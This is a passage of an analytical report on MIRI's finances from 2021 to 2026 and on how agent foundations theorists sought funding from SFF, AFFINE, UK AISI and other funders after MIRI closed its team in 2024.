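In its end-of-year update for 2024, MIRI projected reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years at its planned staffing. It ended the year with slightly less, $15.2 million in net assets, having spent $6.5 million rather than the $5.6 million it had expected. That would still cover more than two years at $7 million a year, the top of its expected spending range for 2025.

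### The 2021 windfall

Two cryptocurrency gifts account for most of the 2021 peak. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes both. An anonymous investor, who had given about $1 million in 2017, donated tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, then unexpectedly gave MIRI ether worth $4,378,159. Together the gifts came to just under $20 million, or 78% of the year's revenue of $25,558,423.

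MIRI's later tax records support this account. Charities exclude "unusual grants" when they calculate how broad their public support is. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, lists $5.3 million in 2021 donations after this exclusion, about $20.5 million less than the full amount. The excluded sum is roughly $492,000 more than MIRI announced for the two gifts. MIRI also recorded a loss of about $495,000 on asset sales in 2021, so it probably entered the tokens at their value on arrival and sold them for slightly less. The loss also explains why donations exceed revenue for 2021 in the table.

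Open Philanthropy was due to pay MIRI about $4.4 million in 2021, which would be most of the remaining $5.3 million. The drop to $1.6 million in 2022 could have happened without many donors leaving, because the largest regular grant was ending and the cryptocurrency gifts were one-off. Donations kept falling, and by 2024 they covered only 9% of MIRI's spending. Some supporters may have lost interest, but MIRI was doing hardly any fundraising.

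MIRI ran no fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025, which it credited to major support it received in 2020 and 2021. It planned one for 2024 but dropped the plan after finding that it still had just over two years of reserves, more than it had usually held when fundraising.

Without the two gifts from people with cryptocurrency fortunes, MIRI's net assets would have been roughly zero by the end of 2023, assuming it otherwise spent and raised the same amounts. In practice, it would have noticed the problem earlier and appealed to donors or cut its budget. A shortage of money might then have ended the agent foundations team before its sponsors' pessimism did. The gifts allowed MIRI's leaders to decide on other grounds.

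MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of the larger gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the last $5.6 million only from 2025. It therefore could not yet spend some of its reserves when the team left in June 2024. But at the end of 2024, after MIRI had paid all its bills, about $9 million of its net assets had no donor restrictions. The limit could not have forced it to close a small team, especially since the rest of the gift would be available six months after the team left.

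### What a small theory team would have cost

According to ProPublica, Garrabrant's pay and benefits in 2023 came to about $207,000. If a theory researcher costs $250,000 a year including payroll taxes, office space and administration, a team of four would cost $1 million a year, about 6% of the $16 million in reserves that MIRI projected for the end of 2024.

MIRI expected to spend $6.5–7 million in 2025. Using the middle of that range, the reserves last

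$16 million ÷ $6.75 million ≈ 2.4 years without the team

$16 million ÷ $7.75 million ≈ 2.1 years with it

The difference is about four months. MIRI generally aims to hold at least two years of reserves, and in this example funding the team uses up most of the margin above that target. With the $15.2 million it actually had, MIRI would have ended up just below two years.

MIRI's leaders also expected to have less money when they made the decision than MIRI ended up with. In December 2024, MIRI wrote that earlier in the year it had expected its reserves to fall below two years of spending by then. It attributed the better result to spending less than planned and to good returns on the stocks and bonds that made up most of its reserves. Its leaders could not count on either in the spring, so a permanent cost of $1 million a year may have looked harder to afford then than it does in hindsight.

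This is probably the best evidence that money played some part. But expecting to miss a two-year target is very different from being unable to pay salaries, and MIRI was recruiting for other teams during the same months. Its budget had also grown by about $1.6 million in 2023, more than the total cost of the team in the example. Yudkowsky's reported pay alone rose from about $188,000 to $573,000 that year. The filings contain no reason for the increase, but organisations in financial trouble don't usually raise their spending this way.

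Closing the team did not save MIRI much money in 2024. MIRI reported about $822,000 in pay and other compensation for Garrabrant and Demski that year, although the team left at the end of June. Garrabrant's total was two and a half times what it had been in 2023. MIRI did not explain in the filing why the "other compensation" was unusually large, so these totals are a poor guide to either man's compensation in a normal year.

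### Other claims on the money and on the leaders' time

MIRI could pay for a team, but the money would come from reserves it had other plans for. It was hiring for communications and technical governance, and its projection of just over two years already allowed for some of those hires. The $1 million in the example could instead pay for four governance researchers at the same cost per person. MIRI had two people on its governance team in April 2024 and wanted at least five by the end of the year, so four hires would take the team one past that minimum.

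If MIRI's leaders thought that four governance researchers would do more good than four theorists, they had a reason to close the team with $16 million in the bank, and would have had the same reason with $50 million. Only MIRI's own plans committed the reserves, and it could have changed those plans if it had still believed in the research. The team therefore lost the competition for money because the leaders had lost hope in its work.

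More donations would have paid for more staff, but not for more of those leaders' time, which was probably harder to replace than the money. A theory team needs someone who can judge whether its ideas are making progress, and at MIRI that had been the job of the team's sponsors, Soares and Yudkowsky, who were best able to direct this research. In the same newsletter that announced the team's departure, MIRI listed a new website, a book and an online reference work among the projects it was exploring. A member of its communications staff later wrote that much of MIRI's energy in 2024 had gone into hiring, setting up new teams and moving to a larger office.

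MIRI did not give a lack of time as its reason. The team was experienced, and its members went on to work independently, so they may not have needed much direction. Fiscal sponsorship would also have moved their salaries to outside donors and left MIRI's leaders with little to supervise. The rejection of fiscal sponsorship suggests that neither money nor time was the whole explanation.

### Whether MIRI feared for future donations

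A charity with plenty of money can still cut a programme because it doubts that anyone will fund it later. According to this objection, MIRI's leaders saw no donor who would fund agent foundations once the 2021 gifts ran out, so they closed the team while they could still do it in an orderly way. The fall in donations after 2021 would have given them reason to worry.

In its 2024 update, MIRI worried that the funders of its alignment research might not pay for communications and policy, and that it would have to change its plans drastically if this new work proved harder to fund. That gave MIRI some reason to keep a respected research team, which might have helped it keep donors who disliked the new strategy.

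The update gives the objection a little support. MIRI thought it entirely possible that the new work would be easier to fund than the old, because warnings about extinction had become more familiar and the case for the new strategy was simpler and less technical. This implies that alignment theory is hard to raise money for. But MIRI wrote this half a year after the team had left, when it was inviting donors to support its new plans, and it presented both outcomes as open. It never wrote that a lack of future donors had counted against agent foundations.

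### The 2025 fundraiser

A year later, MIRI's reserves had shrunk enough for it to ask for donations. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and end the year with $10 million. Its central forecast for the 2026 budget was $8 million, which left it $6 million short of two years' reserves, so it set out to raise $6 million. SFF promised to match the first $1.6 million in donations.

Funding the agent foundations team would have widened this gap. If MIRI had paid for the four researchers in the example starting in July 2024, it would have spent another $1.5 million by the end of 2025, leaving $8.5 million. The team would also have added $1 million to each year's budget, raising the two-year target to $18 million. MIRI would then have needed $9.5 million from donors instead of $6 million. It could afford the team in June 2024, but without new donors the team would have strained its finances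 within two years.

The fundraiser brought in $1,802,437 from about 350 donors, plus the full match, for a total of $3,402,437, or 57% of the target. MIRI called it the largest fundraiser in its history. Donors gave about $515,000 before 25 December and nearly $1.3 million from then until the end of the year. MIRI noted that cryptocurrency prices had been low, which may have discouraged some people who had given generously in boom years.

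Donors who had given before provided 62% of the direct donations, or about $1.1 million, almost as much as MIRI had received from everyone in 2023. This partly answers MIRI's question about its old supporters, since some were evidently willing to pay for its new work. Whether they would have given more for agent foundations is unknown, because MIRI didn't offer them that choice.

The shortage ended within weeks. In January 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the fundraising target, and Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million. MIRI wrote that the fundraiser and these gifts had roughly tripled its reserves. They would bring its reserves to about $26 million, including the $10 million it had expected to hold at the end of 2025.

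MIRI could not have known in 2024 that these gifts were coming, so they don't show that keeping the team would have been prudent. MIRI's response to them is better evidence. It said the gifts would let it hire with much more confidence and carry out ambitious plans, but it did not mention bringing back agent foundations, which by then would have cost about 4% of its reserves a year.

In late 2025, MIRI was still supporting a small amount of in-house alignment research, but it did not disclose the subject or the cost. It forecast $2.3 million for research in 2026, but that figure also included most of its governance work, so only part of it can be for alignment. MIRI's 2024 filing lists a single research grant of $119,058 to an individual, without stating the subject. Its description of that year's research programme covers only technical governance, although the agent foundations team was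 on the payroll for half the year.

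## What happened to researchers who kept asking for money

After June 2024, researchers who still had hope in agent foundations had to seek funding without MIRI. How they fared is the closest thing to a direct test of the two explanations. Several found money. In 2025, one SFF round recommended about $1.7 million for theorists in or close to the field, more than the $1 million a year that a team of four might have cost MIRI. However, a single donor supplied all of it, and little is known about unsuccessful applicants.

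### Members of the former team

Demski had no grant when he published *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, but he had lost his job little more than a month earlier. SFF held its grant round in the second half of 2024, so it had probably not decided anything when he posted. His post is good evidence of how draining the search was, but not of what funders thought of his research.

Demski did not expect Patreon to become his main source of income, and that would have required many small donors. The highest level of support he offered at first seems to have been $50 a month. A commenter proposed a level of $10,000 a month, which would roughly cover an alignment researcher's salary. To raise that much, Demski would have needed 200 supporters at $50 or 20 at $500. Someone promptly signed up at $500 once he offered that level, and other readers urged him to ask for more.

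It is unclear what Demski has lived on since. He has kept working on the same problems, and in 2026 he was a mentor at a seminar on alignment theory. AFFINE, which organised the seminar, quotes him in its account as saying that with Claude 4.8, one of Anthropic's AI models, he could "just keep going and keep making progress". Such a model costs far less than a colleague, so it may have made this research easier to do without an employer, though researchers still need an income.

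Even less is known about Garrabrant's income. Neither he nor Demski is on SFF's lists of recommended grants for 2024 and 2025. Those lists cover most but not all recommendations, and either man could have received money through a group or from a private donor. Both may also have had savings. If the unusually large "other compensation" in MIRI's 2024 tax filing was severance pay, they had some time before they needed a grant.

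The clearest record is that of Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician who had worked on agent foundations at MIRI. His grants came through SFF, where evaluators called recommenders each draw a curve for every application, showing how much good they think another dollar would do at each level of funding. The donor draws similar curves for how much he wants to rely on each recommender. Software combines the curves to divide the money, and the donor can adjust the result. The donor in both rounds was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype. SFF deliberately favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, which should help unusual research that most evaluators find hard to judge.

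The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $103,000 for Eisenstat's research. All of it came from the three-member Freedom Track, one of SFF's two specialised panels, and none from the six recommenders on the Main Track.

SFF also calculated, in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), that its recommenders would have given Eisenstat another $130,000 if they had had $10 million more to distribute. That would have made the round about 53% larger and his grant about 126% larger. The size of the round therefore partly limited his funding. The recommenders thought he could use more money well, but they gave other projects priority.

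Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $593,000 for the "Eisenstat Research Program", almost six times the previous year's amount, while the round as a whole nearly doubled. This time the Main Track gave the largest part, $251,000.

In both rounds, SFF named MIRI as one of two charities to receive Eisenstat's money, and in 2025 MIRI's share was half. MIRI was therefore willing to handle donations for at least one theorist within about six months of deciding not to host its former team as a separate group. It may have objected to the work of hosting a whole team, or it may have had more hope for Eisenstat's research than for the rest. The other charity, Ashgro, also receives grants for many other AI safety projects. Researchers who lost MIRI as an employer could evidently still find someone to do their accounts, but it was harder to find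 another employer that would raise the money.

### AFFINE

In the discussion under MIRI's newsletter, the supporter who had drafted an open letter against closing the team described spending several weeks advising the researchers on forming an organisation and looking for fiscal sponsorship. The supporter thought this would probably work for most of them, but they had not agreed on a leader or an agenda. The likely short-term solution was an umbrella organisation for people pursuing their own projects.

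Another commenter thought that was the right way to start. They would welcome a shared direction if it emerged from exploration, but thought trying hard to agree on an agenda would be a mistake. The supporter mostly agreed. This seems like good advice for research on questions that nobody knows how to frame yet, but it makes fundraising harder, because a grant-maker has no plan to evaluate and has to bet on the people.

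AFFINE, short for Agent Foundations Field Network, was such an umbrella. SFF's 2025 list shows two recommendations for it.

- $165,000 for technical research, including $43,000 from the Main Track and $97,000 from the Freedom Track
- $79,000 for "algorithm design", with nothing from the Main Track and $64,000 from the Freedom Track

The remaining $40,000 came from a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves, bringing the total to $244,000. The organiser who called AFFINE's money from SFF relatively small didn't give a date or the amount requested, so the comment may not refer to these grants. But AFFINE isn't on the 2024 list, and the description fits. A theorist might have cost MIRI $250,000 a year, so the two grants would pay for one person for about a year. If four people shared the money, each would get $61,000, which might support an independent researcher for a while in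 a cheap city.

By 2026 AFFINE was mainly trying to train new people. Its organiser, Mateusz Bagiński, had moved into agent foundations from cognitive science and programming, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher and co-author of *Logical Induction*, had mentored him. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), posted on the public fundraising website Manifund, asked for $179,520 to run a month-long seminar in a Czech chateau. With up to $1,616,120, AFFINE would also pay about ten participants to continue for another 11 months.

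Demski commented that he was enthusiastic and trusted the organisers' taste. Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself, was more doubtful. He thought the proposal lacked a theory of which mental skills the work needs and how to teach them. In his experience, students avoided the hard problem by studying linear algebra or reading other people's papers, because they knew how to proceed with those. Bagiński replied that the team knew about this danger and would try to teach the skills, but didn't expect most people to acquire them. Participants first had to understand what others had tried and why it had failed. Mayer still expected the project to do some good, and he later became one of its mentors.

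A private funder paid for the seminar in February 2026. It ran from late April to late May with thirty participants, and its mentors included Kosoy and Demski. When AFFINE advertised the places, it was looking for money to pay stipends, so taking part could mean a month without income.

AFFINE wrote afterwards that the field's incentives reward legible work. Most training programmes expect results within months, and the only dependable way to get them in an unsettled field is to accept someone's framing of the problem too early. AFFINE told its participants that it would not judge them on output, but at first they didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The guessing ended when AFFINE told them they were there to work on ambitious theory and should not attempt anything they could make real progress on in a month.

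This is a reasonable way to protect slow thinking, but it leaves a donor with very little to measure. AFFINE admitted that it could not measure its main goal, freeing people to think without regard to output. Participants gave it an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. That shows they valued the month, which may be what the private funder cared about, but it is too early to know whether any of them will produce good theory.

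The seminar's success did not quickly make its organisers financially secure. About a month after it ended, AFFINE asked on Manifund for enough money to pay its core team the minimum wage for two months while it prepared a second seminar, planned for January 2027. It also planned a longer fellowship and hoped eventually to build a hub and support several research organisations. Two years after MIRI's team left, the institutional home that its supporters had wanted did not yet exist.

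### Other theorists

SFF's 2025 round also supported people whose income had never depended on MIRI's team. The table shows its recommendations for researchers in or close to agent foundations. A dash means the 2024 list doesn't name the researcher, possibly because they didn't apply.

| Recipient | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat | $103,000 | $593,000 |
| AFFINE (both grants) | – | $244,000 |
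| John Wentworth | – | $258,000 |
| David Lorell | – | $230,000 |
| James Payor | – | $202,000 |
| CORAL | – | $140,000 |
| Total | $103,000 | $1,667,000 |
| Share of the round | 0.5% | 4.9% |

SFF describes these grants only as general support, so their place in the table depends on what each recipient usually works on.

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who study natural abstractions, received two grants totaling $488,000 through the charity Lightcone Infrastructure. They had $330,000 of this before the round finished, because SFF makes quick advance payments that it calls speculation grants. These suit researchers who have no employer to pay them between rounds.

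James Payor's best-known result is a theorem related to Löb's that helps prove when agents that can reason about each other will cooperate. He received a speculation grant of $210,000, slightly more than the recommended amount, and SFF's rules let him keep the larger sum.

Vanessa Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesianism MIRI praised in 2020, leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which received $140,000 through Ashgro. Kosoy has not retreated. Recruiting students for a 2026 summer fellowship, she called her agenda the last best chance of solving the technical alignment problem. She also wrote that exceptional students might get paid positions at CORAL afterwards, depending partly on funding. Money seems to limit how fast CORAL's work can grow.

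Alex Altair, a former MIRI fellow, leads a small agent foundations group called Dovetail. The group appears in neither SFF list, but it may not have applied, and it could have been funded by individuals or another fund. A group can exist for years without appearing in the grant records that outsiders usually check.

The $1.67 million is a small part of a $34.33 million round, but it's a large sum for a field with so few full-time researchers. About $9.7 million of the round was in matching pledges, which applicants would receive only if they raised money elsewhere. SFF's software gave applicants a higher score for choosing such a pledge. None of the recipients in the table has one, so their funding doesn't depend on raising more elsewhere, and they got it without the scoring advantage.

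Groups whose theory is closer to today's AI systems did not obviously do better. Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to neural networks, got $343,000 in 2024 and $276,000 in 2025, $206,000 of it as a matching pledge. Timaeus received no more than Eisenstat in 2025, which suggests that SFF's recommenders thought research outside neural networks was also worth supporting.

The average of the recommenders' opinions is a better measure of broad support than the grants in the table, which one or two fans on a panel could in principle explain because SFF favours individual enthusiasm. SFF gives some money to the choices of the simulated recommender, which counts everyone's curves equally. In 2025 those choices came to $3.58 million, of which $342,000, or 9.6%, went to the recipients in the table, almost twice their share of the round as a whole. The result can be very different for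 a project with a few strong supporters. MIRI, for example, received $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track and nothing from the simulated average.

Support for the theorists was probably fairly broad, although the Fairness Track, whose three members cared most about other questions, gave nothing to anyone in the table. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how broad the support was, because the simulated recommender has a small budget and spends it where the first dollars do the most good, which favours small projects.

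Two of the six recommenders on the Main Track that year were Soares and Bourgon, the former and current leaders of MIRI. Soares, whose loss of hope had helped end MIRI's team, was now advising the donor who could replace its salaries. SFF doesn't publish how each recommender allocated money, so Soares may have supported Eisenstat, opposed AFFINE, or left both to others. Either way, SFF's judgement was not fully independent of MIRI's. But when Soares and Bourgon joined, the Main Track went from giving these recipients nothing in 2024 to giving them $634,000, which suggests that MIRI's pessimism didn't dominate its decisions.

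Relying on one donor also makes the field's funding fragile. Tallinn was the only funder in both rounds, and SFF makes new recommendations each year. If he or the recommenders he trusts changed their minds, almost everyone in the table would have to look for money again at the same time.

### Calls that theorists could answer

Theorists have had more places to apply since 2025. The largest new programme clearly open to theory is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. It started in July 2025 with more than £15 million and has grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Its backers also include the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British agency that funds high-risk research.

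One of the two questions in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* is how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions. Tiling research is about when a system would keep its safeguards, so it could qualify for funding. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* also says the project deliberately concentrates on areas the AI safety community underrates.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, so at most 7.5% succeeded. The first round of judging assessed each idea's actionability, relevance, feasibility and originality, and the team's ability. Actionability is probably the hardest of these criteria for agent foundations to meet, as the field's own researchers admit that their theorems are far from giving practical advice.

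It funded mathematics and learning theory, among other fields, but both are much broader than agent foundations, so the list of fields doesn't show whether any agent foundations researcher won a grant. UK AISI describes three winners in detail. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to make the training of AI models more predictable.

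The third project comes closest to agent foundations. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues use the economics of rules, incentives and information to study how people might control AI systems. They ask, for example, what a designer should let a system remember or forget. This is publicly funded mathematical theory about agents, but its leaders hold chairs at famous universities and use methods that economists have tested for decades. Dewey had counted the lack of support among AI researchers against MIRI's work, and a theory of agents may still be easier to fund if an established discipline accepts its methods.

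ARIA is also a partner in a 2026 funding call about the risks of many AI agents interacting. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers grants of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, and independent researchers can apply. Results like Payor's, about when agents can safely cooperate, would seem to fit. Someone who studies how a single agent can trust its own future reasoning would have to change the question or overstate how well it fits. The foundation expected to name the winners in autumn 2026.

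Coefficient Giving takes general applications and called for proposals on technical safety in 2025, but it finds most of its grants through its own research, which favours people its staff already follow. If it used the 2025 call to fund one of the people Habryka named, for the work they think most important, that would be strong evidence against his claim that they can't get the funder's money. It is unclear whether it has made such an award.

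Some of the most relevant decisions were still pending in early October 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to distribute $20–40 million and announce its recommendations that autumn. Habryka, who had sharply criticized Moskovitz's earlier cuts, had also started Lightcone Commons, a fund that used SFF's method but aimed for four rounds a year and shorter applications. Tallinn and Moskovitz were among its first donors, so Moskovitz's money could reach agent foundations through it. Its first recommendations were due on 23 October.

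### What a small grant means

SFF's recommenders were more generous to individuals than to AFFINE, the group that was supposed to house several former MIRI researchers. AFFINE received $244,000, and Eisenstat alone received more than twice as much. AFFINE's grant could mean that the recommenders doubted the research, but if they simply had a low opinion of MIRI-style theory, it would be odd for them to give him so much.

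AFFINE more likely suffered because it lacked a leader and an agenda. A recommender who knows a mathematician's past work can judge what he is likely to do next, but the value of an umbrella group depends on who joins and how they use their freedom. Wentworth and Lorell, who had an established line of research, also did well. However, the grants would show the same difference in size if Eisenstat had asked for $1 million and AFFINE for $250,000, and SFF does not publish requests.

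AFFINE's 2026 appeal shows how an applicant's own figures can lead to a small grant. In it, AFFINE told donors what share of the project's full value each level of funding would achieve.

| Total funding | Share of full value | Gain per extra $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $180,000 | 44% | 0.24 points |
| $240,000 | 70% | 0.43 points |
| $1,616,000 | 100% | 0.02 points |

The first row averages over everything up to $180,000. By these figures, a dollar between $180,000 and $240,000 did about twenty times as much good as a dollar above $240,000. A donor who accepted them would fund the seminar and a minimal fellowship, then spend the rest elsewhere, even if the donor admired the research. One of the organisers later conceded that the curve probably overestimated what they could do on a very tight budget. Still, SFF's method relies on similar curves drawn by its recommenders, so it is partly designed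 to produce small grants to small groups.

A single refusal is weak evidence that a funder doubts agent foundations, because a fund without such doubts may also refuse most applications. The LTFF has published one of the few counts of applications and acceptances. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that it accepted 159 of 825 applications, or 19.3%. Suppose one fund with that acceptance rate treats agent foundations like any other subject, and another never funds it. The first refuses about 81% of agent foundations applications, and the second refuses all of them. A refusal is therefore only 1.24 times as likely from the second fund as from the first. For a programme like the Alignment Project, with a success rate of at most 7.5%, the ratio is about 1.08.

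Many refusals together would say more. If ten separate applications to funds with the LTFF's success rate all failed, that would be about 8.5 times as likely if the funds were hostile as if they were neutral:

1 ÷ 0.807¹⁰ ≈ 8.5

This assumes the decisions are independent and the applications are of ordinary quality. Grant-makers talk to each other, and they can all reject the same weak proposal, so the true figure would be lower. Nobody has published a series of applications like this for agent foundations. The LTFF's count also ends three months before MIRI's team left, and the fund has not released a similar report for a long time. Its recent decisions would be the most useful to see because so many of its applicants are individuals.

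SFF's published results leave out another group of applicants, the theorists who fail to win a speculation grant. Applicants need this grant to be sure that the recommenders will consider their proposals. The results also omit people who never applied because they expected to fail, and those who took a job at an AI company when their savings ran out.

The researchers who remain visible are mostly those who had the best chance of getting funded. Eisenstat, Wentworth and Kosoy had reputations before 2024, and Tallinn's advisers could ask people who knew their work. Their grants are good evidence that at least one major donor had not withdrawn from agent foundations. They are much weaker evidence about the prospects of an unknown mathematician who wants to start now and can no longer apply to MIRI.
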